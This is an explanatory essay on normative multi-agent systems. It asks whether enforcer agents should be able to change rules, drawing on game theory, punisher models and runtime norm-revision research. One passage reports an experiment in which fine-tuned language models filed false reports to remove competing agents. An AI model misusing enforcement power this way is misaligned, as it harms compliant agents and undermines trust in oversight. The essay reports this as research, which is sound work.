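# Should agents that enforce norms be able to change them? Rule-changing power in multi-agent systems

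## Norms, enforcers and the power to change rules

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. The agents are usually computer programs, such as the bidding programs on an electronic market, but they can also be robots or people. In an online game, for example, the players and automated characters form a multi-agent system. Because the agents often work for owners who want different things, designers commonly give the system norms, which are explicit rules about what an agent must, may or must not do. They may also appoint some agents to detect and punish violations. People have long asked whether human officials who enforce rules should also have the power to change them, and the same question arises for software enforcers once they have interests of their own.

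A parking warden paid a fixed salary has little reason to care where the yellow lines are. If the warden instead received a share of each fine and could repaint the lines, they would probably move them to collect more fines.

### What makes a multi-agent system normative

Agents can break norms, unlike other limits on behaviour. If an auction program refuses every late bid, for example, bidders cannot break the rule against bidding late. Researchers use the term regimentation for making violations impossible instead of punishing them. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes norms as soft constraints and concludes that the system has to monitor behaviour and apply sanctions, which are losses it imposes on agents for violations.

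Regimentation has drawbacks as a way to do without enforcers. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, point out that it limits agents' autonomy, and that the central authorities that usually rely on it become impractical in large, widely distributed systems. In physical settings, it can also block an action without preventing the unwanted outcome. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, gives the example of a building whose control system blocks any command that would push a room past its temperature limit. The room may still overheat because of disturbances that the system's model leaves out.

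The field's first agreed definition dates from a 2005 symposium in Hatfield, England. It describes a normative multi-agent system as a multi-agent system together with normative systems, where a normative system is the whole set of norms in force and the roles and procedures for applying and changing them. The definition also requires that agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and that the normative systems specify how, and how far, agents may change them. Boella and his co-authors wanted this second condition because they objected to Jones and Carmo's 2001 definition, partly because it excluded any control by the agents over the set of norms.

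Rule change was therefore part of the subject from the start. The definition leaves open which agents may change the rules, so enforcers could be among them. *Ten Challenges for Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) reports a later definition, agreed at a second workshop, which lists mechanisms to create, modify and enforce norms but does not specify whether the same agents should run them.

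Which norms an enforcer can change matters a good deal. A regulative norm requires or forbids an action, such as parking on the yellow line. A constitutive norm defines what counts as what. For example, a car with one wheel over the line counts as parked on it. A procedural norm sets out how officials apply or change the other rules, such as a requirement that the council give a month's public notice before moving the line. The power to change constitutive norms is easy to overlook. Suppose a warden cannot change the parking ban but can decide that a wheel within a hand's breadth of the line counts as over it. More drivers will pay fines, even though the wording of the ban stays the same.

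Procedural norms can also govern one another. Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources, distinguished three levels of rules. The lowest governs day-to-day action, collective-choice rules govern how those rules are changed, and constitutional-choice rules govern collective choice itself. Ghoroghi adopts her hierarchy for AI agents that control heating, energy and transport. He uses the word "constitution" only for higher-order rules that are harder to amend than the rules beneath them and are enforced by machinery separate from the agents.

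### Three powers and who holds them

Authority over other agents can include the power to judge whether a violation occurred, to sanction the violator and to change the norm. A parent at the dinner table has all three powers. A football referee judges and punishes but cannot rewrite the offside rule, and a bailiff only collects what a court has ordered.

Yan and colleagues divide the work more finely, into five capabilities that they take from an earlier model of sanctioning. A Detector notices behaviour that the norms cover, and an Evaluator decides whether it breaks them and which sanction fits. Together, these two exercise the power to judge. An Executor applies the sanction, a Controller checks whether past sanctions had any effect, and a Legislator revises the norms and sanctions based on the record. An agent may have only some of these capabilities.

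In a small example from the same work, an agent named alice must complete a task within three seconds or be fined. A second agent, bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine or be removed from the system. The software that interprets the norms, not bob, determines that alice is in breach, and neither agent can change the deadline. The main case study, a plant that fills yoghurt bottles, lets several agents detect violations, evaluate them and apply sanctions, but omits the Legislator for simplicity.

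Giving agents the power to both judge and punish can do damage even when the norms stay fixed. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, had language models compete at marketing products, answering users as rival chatbots and fishing a shared lake, under norms that the researchers supplied. Any agent could report another, and in the simplest version a report removed the accused at once, so the accuser was also judge and enforcer. Half the agents were bad actors, some of them models that the researchers had fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as bad advice and insecure code. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned models filed false reports against competitors, and compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. In the fishery, where one agent's overfishing hurts everyone, the same models' reports were mostly accurate.

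A population with that many bad actors is a severe test, so the result doesn't show how often such abuse would occur elsewhere. Still, the fine-tuned agents misused enforcement mainly where they gained from it, which is the behaviour to worry about in an enforcer that can also change the rules.

The power to propose a norm change is different from the power to adopt one. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) lets participating agents request changes, which special "synthesizer" agents then draft. In the simulated fishery of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and are subject to those that pass.

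An ordinary agent is subject to the norms and has no enforcement role. An enforcer detects violations and applies sanctions. A rule-maker has rule-changing power, the recognised ability to add, remove or alter norms, including the definition of a violation. One agent can fill more than one of these roles. The fishery's agents, for example, are both ordinary agents and rule-makers. An agent that is both an enforcer and a rule-maker is a harder case.

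### From a single authority to officials with interests

Early models could hardly represent that case because they had no separate officials. Boella and van der Torre (2003), in *Norm governed multiagent systems*, observed that researchers typically modelled the normative system as "a single authority" imposing obligations and permissions on everyone else. They instead assigned monitoring and punishment to separate "defender agents", which the rule-issuing system monitors in turn. Treating enforcers as agents in their own right raises the questions of what goals each one has and what it would do with more power.

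*Ten Challenges* sets out five levels in the development of such systems, according to how much say the agents have over norms:

1. **Off-line norm design.** The designer imposes the norms and the system enforces them automatically.
2. **Norm representation.** The norms are explicit, so agents can refer to them when they communicate and negotiate, and can form simple organisations.
3. **Norm manipulation.** Agents add and remove norms, following the rules of the normative system itself.
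4. **Social reality.** Norms grow out of the agents' interaction, and communities make and maintain their own.
5. **Moral reality.** The norms create a new ethics, a prospect that Boella and colleagues leave to the future.

Agents can first change rules at level 3, so that is where the question of who should have this power arises. At the first two levels, the worst an enforcer can do is enforce badly. According to Boella and colleagues, existing systems had reached one of the first three levels by 2008, and research was moving to the fourth. The reporting experiments of Ye and Steinhardt belong at level 2 because the agents read the norms but have no procedure for changing them. The self-governing fishery belongs at level 3.

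Officials still exist at Level 4. Boella and colleagues take an example from EverQuest, an online game owned by Sony. Sony meant one of the game's monsters, the Sleeper, to be unkillable. Close to 200 players from rival groups joined forces and nearly killed it before Sony intervened to save it. Sony let the players win the next day, but most discussion of the episode has focused on the trust the company lost. Although the players had organised themselves without anyone's permission, Sony could still overrule them mid-fight because it had power over the game.

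### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Predicting what an enforcer would do with more power requires some game theory, the study of situations in which each agent's result depends on what the others choose. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one agent. A best response is the choice that gives an agent its highest payoff, given the others' choices. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice.

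The prisoners' dilemma illustrates all of these. Two agents share a resource, and each can either hold back or take more. The middle column of the table gives the original payoffs from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, with the first agent's number first. The right-hand column subtracts 2 from the payoff of any agent that takes more, as a sanction would.

| Choices | No sanction | Sanction of 2 for taking more |
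|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First takes more, second holds back | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| First holds back, second takes more | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Both take more | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without the sanction, taking more is the best response to either choice by the other agent (3 beats 2, and 1 beats 0). The only equilibrium is for both to take more, which gives each agent 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both held back. With the sanction, holding back is the best response to either choice (2 beats 1, and 0 beats −1), so the equilibrium is for both to hold back, which both prefer. Some games have several equilibria, and predicting the outcome then requires a further reason for the agents to expect the same one.

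In the table, the sanction is applied every time, to the right agent, and nobody profits from it. When an enforcer is in charge, none of that is guaranteed, because punishing becomes a choice with its own payoff. If the enforcer also decides what counts as "taking more", it can rewrite the right-hand column.

Agents may also be able to leave. CORE Econ's *The importance of options outside of the game* defines an outside option as the payoff a player gets by not taking part in the interaction. This option affects the terms even for those who stay. In a worked example in CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, a firm named Bunker makes an offer to a worker who could move to another town, where the worker's quality of life would be 50. Bunker offers 51, just enough to keep the worker, and makes a profit of 169. When life elsewhere improves to 80, Bunker raises its offer to 81 and its profit drops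 to 139. The worker is 30 points better off without having moved. An enforcer who sets the rules for others is somewhat like Bunker, and how much it can take depends partly on how well the others would do without it.

### The design question

Should a designer let enforcers change the norms in a system where they already judge violations and apply sanctions, and where every agent, enforcers included, chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff? The answer may differ between a regulative norm, the constitutive norm that defines a violation, and the procedural norms that govern how rules change.

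It also depends on whether anyone can stop them. Blocking power is the ability to halt a proposed change and keep the existing rule, the status quo, in force. The designer could give it to the ordinary agents, who would have to live under the new rule, or to other officials, such as a separate rule-maker or a reviewer who takes no part in enforcement. Those officials would have their own payoffs too. The full question is therefore which norms, if any, an enforcer should be able to change, by what procedure, and who should be able to block the change.

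## How enforcement works when the rules are fixed

An enforcer that cannot change the rules can still punish the wrong agents, or nobody at all, so a designer has to give it some reason to do its job. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre (2009) start with the earlier problem of a system that has norms but no means of getting agents to follow them. They treat each possible remedy as a change to a game, so that a designer can compare remedies by comparing the resulting games.

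### Removing a move or changing its payoff

One example is a robotic arm that stacks blocks. Block B sits on block A, and block C stands beside them on the floor. The arm can put B on C, or it can move A onto C with B still on top. The designer wants to forbid the second move because it shifts two blocks at once.

Grossi and his co-authors draw this choice as a game tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible move and each end point records the payoffs. The legal branch gives the arm a payoff of 0, and the forbidden branch gives it 1. A norm is a label of the form "under these conditions, this move leads to a violation", placed at the end of the forbidden branch. The label doesn't change the payoffs by itself, so the arm still takes the forbidden branch.

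Regimentation removes that branch, so the arm can make only the legal move, whatever it would prefer. The standard blocks puzzle in AI textbooks, where a block can move only if nothing is on top of it, is the same game with the norm regimented.

Some norms cannot be regimented, because the system has no way to make violations impossible. A library cannot make it impossible to return a book late, for example. In other cases regimentation rules out too much. The only way to guarantee in advance that nobody throws a six is to forbid throwing the die. Grossi and colleagues suggest a milder variant, which they call a retarded precondition. The system lets the act happen, checks the result afterwards and undoes it if it is unacceptable. The player may then throw the die, but a six doesn't count. Similarly, a tax office might accept that someone has left the country, check three years later, and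 withdraw the tax consequences if the person has come back.

Perfect enforcement leaves every branch in place and changes the payoffs so that at least one legal outcome gives the agent more than the best outcome it could reach through a violation. The designer can use fines, rewards or both. In the blocks example, the arm could still make the forbidden move, but it would get 0 for that and 1 for the legal move. Grossi and colleagues count this freedom to break the norm as one reason to prefer enforcement to regimentation, because whoever writes a norm cannot foresee every situation in which an agent will have to apply it.

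In this version the sanction is automatic. In most systems somebody has to impose it.

### Adding an enforcer

Grossi and colleagues therefore extend the tree by adding a second agent, the enforcer, which chooses at each of the old end points whether to punish or reward the arm. The arm gets 1 if it is rewarded and 0 if it is punished, whichever block it moved.

So far, nothing ties the enforcer's choice to the arm's conduct. Doing so takes two enforcement norms. One forbids the enforcer to reward an arm that broke the rule, and the other forbids it to punish an arm that kept the rule. Suppose the designer gives the enforcer 1 for following these norms and 0 for breaking them. The game then has the following payoffs, with the arm's listed first.

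| | Enforcer breaks its norms | Enforcer follows its norms |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm violates** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Arm complies** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the top left cell, the arm moves two blocks and the enforcer rewards it anyway. In the bottom left, the enforcer punishes an arm that did nothing wrong.

The enforcer gets 1 in the right-hand column and 0 in the left, whatever the arm does, so neither left-hand cell can be an equilibrium. When the enforcer follows its norms, the arm gets 1 for compliance and 0 for a violation, which rules out the top right cell as well. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both agents do what the designer wanted and neither can gain by changing its own choice.

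The table leaves out two plans that the tree allows. The enforcer moves after seeing what the arm did, so it could also plan to punish in every case or to reward in every case. If it always punishes, the arm gets 0 either way and may as well violate, and the enforcer gets 1 for punishing the violation. This is also an equilibrium, and a bad one, but it depends on a threat that the enforcer would not carry out. If the arm complied, the enforcer would get 0 for punishing and 1 for rewarding, so it would reward, and an arm that works this out in advance complies.

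The enforcer's payoffs are a more serious weakness. Suppose the enforcer gets 0 in all four cells because nobody rewards it for doing its job properly. The bottom right cell is still an equilibrium, but the top left, where the arm violates and the enforcer rewards it, is now one too. The arm gets 1 there, and the enforcer gains nothing by switching. Good enforcement is now only one possible outcome, even though the fine for the arm hasn't changed.

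### The regress of enforcers

The designer began with one norm to implement and now has three. *Substantive and procedural norms in normative multiagent systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2008) classes the two additions as procedural norms because they give the enforcer a motive to recognise violations and apply sanctions. Lawyers discussed such norms first, since the law has to tell police officers and legislators, as well as everyone else, how to act. But an enforcer can break a procedural norm, just as the arm can break the rule about blocks, so somebody may have to enforce the procedural norm too.

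Grossi and colleagues put the problem in a formula:

Implement(X) = Enforce(X minus Regiment(X))

X is the set of norms that the designer wants agents to follow. Regiment(X) is the part of X that the designer has made impossible to break or has backed with automatic sanctions. Enforce takes the remaining norms and adds all the norms for enforcing them. The result is another set of norms, so the designer has to apply the formula again.

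A library, for example, may require borrowers to return books within two weeks. It can't regiment this norm by making late returns impossible, so after one round the set contains the original norm and two more for the librarian, who must fine late borrowers and must not fine punctual ones. If the librarian is free to ignore those two, the next round adds norms for a supervisor, and the one after that adds norms for whoever watches the supervisor. If a computer issues the fines instead, the librarian's norms are regimented, the borrowers' norm is enforced automatically, and nothing is left to implement. Grossi and colleagues conclude that the process ends only if it reaches a level at which every norm is regimented or automatically enforced.

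The paper's table stops at the enforcer because the enforcer's payoffs of 1 and 0 arrive automatically. If they came from another agent who could withhold them, that agent would need norms as well.

### Punishers with programmed motives

A designer who owns the enforcers can end the regress by programming them. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes an imaginary warehouse where robots from several designers share tools. The warehouse's designer introduces social laws, one of which requires robots to put each tool back after use. In his work on stable social laws, Tennenholtz describes a social law as a set of restrictions that keeps agents from interfering with one another but leaves them enough freedom to act. Then a new designer, under pressure from his bosses, builds a robot that saves time by not putting tools back, and other robots fail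 at their tasks because they can't find the tools.

The warehouse's designer can't control the newcomer but can turn some of the warehouse's own robots into punishers. Their punishing routine is "hardwired", and everybody knows about it.

Brafman and Tennenholtz work out how many punishers this takes. The robots meet in random pairs and play a prisoners' dilemma. If both follow the law, each gets 2. If only one deviates, it gets 10, which is 8 more than it would get by following the law, and its partner gets −10. If both deviate, each gets −5.

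A punisher picks the move that minimizes the deviator's best possible payoff. If the punisher followed the law, the deviator could get 10. If the punisher also deviates, the deviator can get at most −5, which is 7 less than it would get under the law. With p punishers and c law-abiding robots, deviation is no longer worthwhile once 7p is greater than 8c. Protecting seventy law-abiding robots therefore takes more than eighty punishers, which is over half of the designer's robots.

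A harsher punishment reduces the number of punishers needed. If punishers could hold a deviator's payoff to −30, the deviator would lose 32, and any ratio above one punisher for every four law-abiding robots would be enough.

The number of punishers needed also depends on which law the designer picks. In a second version of the game, two robots that follow the law get 0 each, and the other payoffs stay the same. The designer could equally adopt a lopsided law, under which the robot in one position gives way and gets −10 while the other gets 10. The total is still 0, and because the positions are random, every robot still averages 0. But a robot gains much less by breaking the lopsided law. The robot that should give way can only improve from −10 to −5, and its partner already has the highest payoff in the game. By Brafman and Tennenholtz's condition, punishers must make up more than two thirds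 of the robots that a deviator might meet under the even-handed law, but just over a third under the lopsided one.

Grossi and colleagues assume that a designer can study how to implement norms separately from which norms to have. But in the warehouse, two laws that serve the robots equally well can differ by a factor of two in the policing they need, so someone who knows how much policing each law needs has information that whoever writes the rules could use.

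If there are enough punishers, Brafman and Tennenholtz expect them never to punish anybody, because a rational newcomer will see that it gains nothing by deviating. This requires newcomers to calculate correctly, punishers to observe or hear about each deviation, and robots not to break down. Punishers must also carry out the threat even when doing so is against their interests. In the prisoners' dilemma, punishing is in their interest, since a punisher facing a deviator gets −5 for defecting and −10 for cooperating. In other games, the most damaging response may hurt the punisher too, and a punisher free to choose might not punish, but the programming removes that choice. In Grossi's terms, the designer has regimented the enforcement norms, which is possible only for agents the designer controls.

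### A higher authority that watches the enforcers

Boella and van der Torre did not want to rely on that control. They studied large networks, where the computers that hold the files and processing power belong to many different owners. A central authority cannot force an owner to serve or refuse a particular user, but it can give the owner reasons to do so.

The starting point is a "violation game", written A:N, in which an agent, A, decides whether to obey and the normative system, N, responds. A chooses by predicting that response, which it can do by treating N as an agent with its own goals and considering what N would want to do next.

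Boella and van der Torre, in *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, define an obligation through these goals. An agent is under an obligation to do something if four things hold:

- The authority wants it done.
- If the agent fails to do it, the authority has the goal of counting the failure as a violation.
- If the authority counts it as a violation, it has the goal of applying a sanction, which it would otherwise prefer not to do.
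- The agent wants to avoid the sanction.

Counting and sanctioning are thus separate decisions, as when a police officer stops a speeding driver and lets her go with a warning.

Boella and van der Torre's 2003 delegation model lengthens the chain of predictions. Ordinary agents predict what the defender agents will do, and the defenders predict what the normative systems monitoring them will do.

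The paper on virtual communities gives the example of a provider that has joined a community whose contract obliges it to open its files to every member. One member asks for access, and the provider has learned from earlier dealings that this member might damage its system. The provider can refuse, but the community's authority can then exclude it for a time. If the provider minds the exclusion less than the damage, it will refuse. The member can foresee this only by working out what the provider expects from the authority, an agent the member itself may never deal with.

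Under the authority's policies, a provider that must forbid something has to treat breaches as violations and sanction them, not just publish the prohibition. The reason Boella and van der Torre give is that nobody can inspect another agent's goals, so the authority has to judge the provider by what it does.

The chain ends at an authority that nobody watches. This lets the calculation finish, since the top authority doesn't have to predict anyone's reaction and the agents below can work backwards from its goals. It is a less convincing answer to the regress. The top authority punishes negligent providers because the modeller gave it that goal. An authority with other goals, or one that found supervision too much trouble, would leave the providers as free to be negligent as Grossi's unpaid enforcer.

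### Enforcers who control one another

Another proposal has no enforcer at the top. In *Enforceable Social Laws*, Boella and van der Torre (2005) extend Tennenholtz's problem of finding social laws that self-interested agents have no reason to break. They separate the choice of a law from the choice of a control system to enforce it, including systems that can observe only part of what agents do. According to Grossi and colleagues, Boella and van der Torre argue that the regress of enforcers stops if enforcers control each other and do not cooperate.

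An example with two parking wardens shows why both conditions matter. Suppose each warden saves 1 unit by skipping a round. Each can fine the other 3 units for a skipped round if there is proof, and keep 1 unit of the fine. A warden who skips can expect a fine, because the colleague profits from imposing it, and would end up with 1 − 3 = −2. Both wardens therefore do their rounds and get 0, and no supervisor is needed.

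The wardens would both do better to skip their rounds and say nothing, which gives each of them a payoff of 1. But either could then fine the other and get 2 instead. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and the town depends on the wardens not cooperating with each other. Over a single day, they probably won't. Wardens who work together for years can punish a betrayal later, which makes a pact of silence easier to keep and the assumption that they don't cooperate harder to defend.

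Requiring proof is just as important, because without it each warden could fine the other for skipping rounds that the other had done. Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned language models abused their reports in much the same way when removing a competitor was profitable. Mutual control therefore needs something outside the two enforcers, such as a reliable record of who did what, and the designer has to prevent the enforcers from controlling that record.

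### The definition of a violation

Boella and van der Torre also describe a norm creation game, written N:A:N, in which the rule itself is a choice. The normative system creates a norm, the agent decides whether to obey it, and the normative system responds. To choose a good norm, the normative system has to predict both the agent's decision and its own response in the violation game that follows.

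Suppose that keeping a library book for an extra week is worth 3 to a borrower. With a fine of 2, the borrower keeps the book and is still 1 better off. A fine of 4 would deter the borrower only if they expected the library to collect it. If collecting the fine costs 6 in staff time, the library will lose 2 by pursuing it, and a borrower who knows that will keep the book. The library would do better to choose a sanction it will be willing to apply, such as suspending the borrower's card, which costs it almost nothing. A borrower who values the card at 4 will then return the book on time.

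Grossi and colleagues, reviewing this work, mention two more effects that such games can explain. A system that sanctions agents without reason weakens its own norms, because agents gain nothing by obeying them. Very heavy sanctions can also fail, because an agent that has already incurred one has little left to lose by breaking more norms.

In the norm creation game, one agent, the authority, can both make a rule and apply it. But it makes the rule only once, before anyone has acted. The rule is then fixed, and the authority can only decide how to respond to the other agent's move.

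The other models fix the definition of a violation even more firmly. In the blocks example, a violation is defined by the label on the forbidden branch, and the enforcer's two norms and its reward all refer to that label. Grossi and colleagues also consider having the designer, not the enforcer, move the label as another way to implement the designer's wishes. In the warehouse, a violation is any departure from the law that the designer chose, and the punishers are programmed with that definition.

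The provider in the virtual community has the most room for judgement, because it decides in each case whether to count an act as a violation. However, the authority's policy defines which acts it ought to count, and the provider cannot change that definition. If it counts wrongly, it commits a violation itself and risks a sanction.

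## Why a designer might let enforcers adjust the rules

Keeping the definition of a violation fixed protects agents from the enforcer, but it also prevents the enforcer from correcting the designer's mistakes. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives the example of a 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a €10,000 fine. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that keeps to the limit needs at least 40. Stricter enforcement would therefore make more cars exceed the designer's 35 minutes.

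A designer could catch that mistake with simple arithmetic. Most mistakes are harder to foresee, especially in an open system, where agents built by different owners can join and leave freely. Dell'Anna and his co-authors argue that a designer often cannot anticipate every state such a system will reach, and that the system's objectives also change as new goals arise and priorities shift.

### Cases the norms do not cover

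Existing norms don't cover every situation. Boella and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a signature, written when everyone signed by hand, which doesn't settle whether a digital signature counts. Human legal systems empower certain officials to decide whether a new thing falls under an old concept, and they want agent systems to do the same. They expect the need to be much greater in virtual worlds, where users keep inventing objects and behaviours. They also want officials to settle conflicts between norms when automated reasoning can't, and enforcers to tolerate a violation when the norm wasn't written for the circumstances and obeying it wouldn't benefit the system.

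Deciding that a digital signature counts as a signature slightly changes a constitutive norm. A designer who gives officials no power to change rules must therefore be available whenever a new kind of case arises, or accept that some cases will go undecided.

### Learning from violations

Enforcers are in a good position to notice that a norm has stopped working. They see which agents break it and in what circumstances, and in a virtual world they may have complete log files. The designer may hear about the problem much later.

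Boella and colleagues argue that when violations increase, the usual remedy is to change or remove the norm rather than enforce it more strictly. Every norm takes resources to communicate, process, maintain and enforce, and they see a natural tendency to have too many. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) give two examples of norms that might need revision: a strict mask rule that most passengers ignore, and a vaccination requirement that stays in force after the pandemic ends.

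This is too strong as a general rule. Boella and his co-authors offer no data for it, and violations also rise when fines are too low or nobody collects them. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's warehouse, the robot that left tools lying around was breaking a good law. An enforcer can't tell from the number of violations whether a law is bad or poorly enforced, so it also has to know whether the system does better when agents obey.

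### Revising fines while the system runs

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz have built software that estimates this. The first version, described in their *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, switched between ready-made norms that the system made impossible to break. In later versions, agents can break the norms, and the software revises the fines instead. The fullest account is their *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*.

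They tested it on a simulated two-lane ring road, where a city council wants short trips and few cars at a standstill. One norm sets a speed limit and another a minimum distance between cars. The software works in a loop:

1. A monitoring component records whether cars obey each norm, fines those that don't, and notes the traffic density and any obstacle on the road. It also checks at regular intervals whether the road is meeting the council's objectives.
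2. A Bayesian network, which is a model that links variables through conditional probabilities, uses these records to estimate how likely the road is to meet the objectives when drivers obey each norm and when they break it.
3. If that likelihood is below a threshold chosen by the designer, a revision component finds the traffic conditions in which the road fails most often and selects new fines for them.
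4. The monitoring component applies the new fines, and the loop repeats until the road reaches the threshold or the software has tried every combination.

Suppose in heavy traffic the road meets the objectives 80% of the time when drivers obey the speed limit and 40% of the time when they break it. If half of them break it, the road meets the objectives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% of the time. To reach a threshold of 70%, the share of violations has to fall to 25%, since 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%.

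To find a fine that will produce this change, the software uses an estimate of what drivers are willing to pay. In one simulated population, a quarter of the drivers would pay up to 2 units to speed, another quarter up to 1, and the rest nothing. A fine of 1 leaves half the drivers with a reason to speed, a fine of 2 leaves a quarter, and a fine of 3 leaves none. Among the fines that would have the intended effect, the software picks the untried one closest to the current fine, which keeps each change small, so it would raise the fine from 1 to 2. If the road did better when drivers broke the limit, the same reasoning would usually lead to a lower fine.

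Dell'Anna and colleagues compare six methods for choosing the direction or size of the change. One, called State-based, addresses the ambiguity of a rise in violations. If the road performs badly even though drivers mostly obey, the method identifies norms that do more good when broken and is meant to increase violations of them. If the road performs badly and drivers mostly disobey, it is meant to reduce violations of the norms that help when obeyed.

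### How well the revisions worked

*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) tests a single norm, the speed limit, with four possible fines in each of four traffic conditions, giving 256 combinations. The better of two methods that used the traffic data, which estimates how large a change is needed, took an average of 4.98 steps to find a combination that met the threshold. Three methods that ignored the data averaged 92.39 steps, but most of that average comes from one method that took 209. A fairer comparison is with the best of the three, which took about 31.

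In one of the six scenarios, most drivers were cautious and the limit was very low. Only 10 of the 256 combinations worked, and all of them left some drivers breaking the limit. With an obstacle on the road and light traffic, for example, the violation rate had to be between 9% and 17%. Maximum fines would have made every driver obey the limit, but they would not have worked. An enforcer judged only by its compliance rate would have had no reason to look for anything better.

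The fuller study has two norms and two traffic conditions, which again gives 256 combinations. Its twelve experiments vary the drivers and the norms, and the number of combinations that work ranges from 3 to 96. The most reliable method calculates the changes to both fines together. It averaged about 1 to 12 revisions, or at most 5% of the combinations. A simpler method calculates each change as if the other fine would stay the same, then changes both. In the hardest experiment, it averaged 52 revisions, compared with 12 for the joint method.

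Dell'Anna and colleagues overstate the joint method's advantage over random search. They write that a random search would explore 98.8% of the combinations in the hardest experiment, but that figure is the share of combinations that fail. A random search that never repeats a combination would find one of the three that work after about 63 revisions on average, having tried roughly a quarter of the combinations. The joint method is still about five times as fast. In the easiest experiment, where 96 combinations work, random search would need fewer than two revisions on average, so the joint method has little room to improve on it.

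The conditions are also favourable, since the software detects every violation and has an accurate estimate of what drivers will pay, and the drivers' preferences never change. On a real road, a dozen revisions would mean drivers had lived under about a dozen sets of fines that didn't work. The results do show that when few choices of fines work, a reviser with good data can correct a designer's poor choice much faster than trial and error.

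### Changing what the norm requires

For some norms, changing the fine is not enough. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, a norm has a condition for when it applies, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline after which it lapses, and a sanction. Dell'Anna and colleagues call a revision a relaxation if it allows more behaviour and a strengthening if it allows less. They call any other revision an alteration.

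The designer could relax the slow road's limit by applying it only in heavy traffic, or by raising it to 20 km/h, which would cut the minimum trip to 30 minutes. Lifting the limit halfway along would also work, because a driver who covers the first 5 kilometres in 20 minutes has 15 minutes left for the rest. A designer could also strengthen a rule. In one example, a 50 km/h limit on a road isn't keeping the neighbourhood quiet. Extending the limit to the surrounding streets would discourage drivers from accelerating as soon as they leave the road.

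Researchers first had to find ways to represent such changes. In the original model of artificial social systems, the designer chooses the social laws before the agents start work. Boella and van der Torre extended that model in *The Evolution of Artificial Social Systems* (2005) to represent laws that change. In *Programming Norm Change* (2010), Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer proposed a way for programmers to write rules that replace norms while a system is running. They distinguished a general norm from the particular duties it has already created. If a library cuts its loan period from two weeks to one, for example, someone who borrowed a book yesterday might have thirteen days left or only six. The programmer has to decide whether the new period applies to existing loans.

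Even when a programming language can carry out a change to a norm, someone has to work out which change to make. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this from records of past behaviour. In its example of cars on a highway, an evaluator outside the revision software labels each car's journey as good or bad for the system's objectives. A norm is mistaken when it permits a bad journey or prohibits a good one. The software generates candidate norms and selects those that best match the labels.

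Deciding whether any norm matches every label is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to do it in a manageable time as the data grow. The software therefore searches only for a norm that makes fewer mistakes than the old one. In a traffic simulation, the revised norms were significantly more accurate than the originals. The labels depended on a combination of carbon dioxide emissions and travel time, and the software improved the norms without being given either criterion.

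### Whose objective the reviser serves

All of these results assume that the reviser pursues the system's objective. On the ring road, the council sets the objectives and the revision component gains nothing from the fines. On the highway, the software treats the evaluator's labels as correct, so whoever supplies the labels largely decides what the next norm prohibits. If an enforcer that kept the fines also labelled the journeys, the software would revise the norms to suit the enforcer just as efficiently.

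The software also keeps revision separate from monitoring and punishment, and passes the data from one component to the other. The enforcers' better information is therefore a reason to share their records with whoever revises the norms, who needn't be an enforcer. The case for letting enforcers change the norms themselves is stronger when their knowledge is hard to record or when a decision can't wait. For example, a parking warden may learn from talking to drivers that most of the cars parked on a yellow line belong to people visiting a new clinic, which a list of number plates would not show.

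Even a loyal reviser may pursue too narrow an objective. Ajmeri, Dell'Anna and colleagues say that revision methods are often based only on whether a norm is effective or whether agents comply with it. They want revisers to also consider whether norms fit the values of the people and organisations in the system. High compliance doesn't show that norms fit those values, because people may obey out of fear of the sanction.

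Their paper is a research agenda, and much of what a reviser would need is still missing. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the drift between norms and values, or on how much drift should trigger a revision. The right pace of change is also unknown, since norms become irrelevant if they change too slowly and agents can't coordinate around them if they change too quickly. Ajmeri and his colleagues also call for fair, transparent and manipulation-resistant ways to choose between proposed revisions. The traffic software could leave these out because nobody in the simulation had a reason to manipulate it.

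### Adjusting a fine or reassigning a duty

The evidence is strongest for letting a reviser adjust a number within bounds. The designer of the ring road can list all 256 combinations of fines before giving the reviser any power. Drivers can also avoid the speeding fine, however high it goes, by keeping to the speed limit, which doesn't change.

The designer still has to choose the bounds carefully. On the ring road, each fine can be anything from 0 to 3. Dell'Anna and colleagues treat a fine of 0 as equivalent to disabling the norm, while a fine of 3 is more than any driver will pay. An official who may only adjust the fine can therefore still repeal the speed limit or make it practically absolute. A designer who wants to keep the norm in force has to set the minimum above zero.

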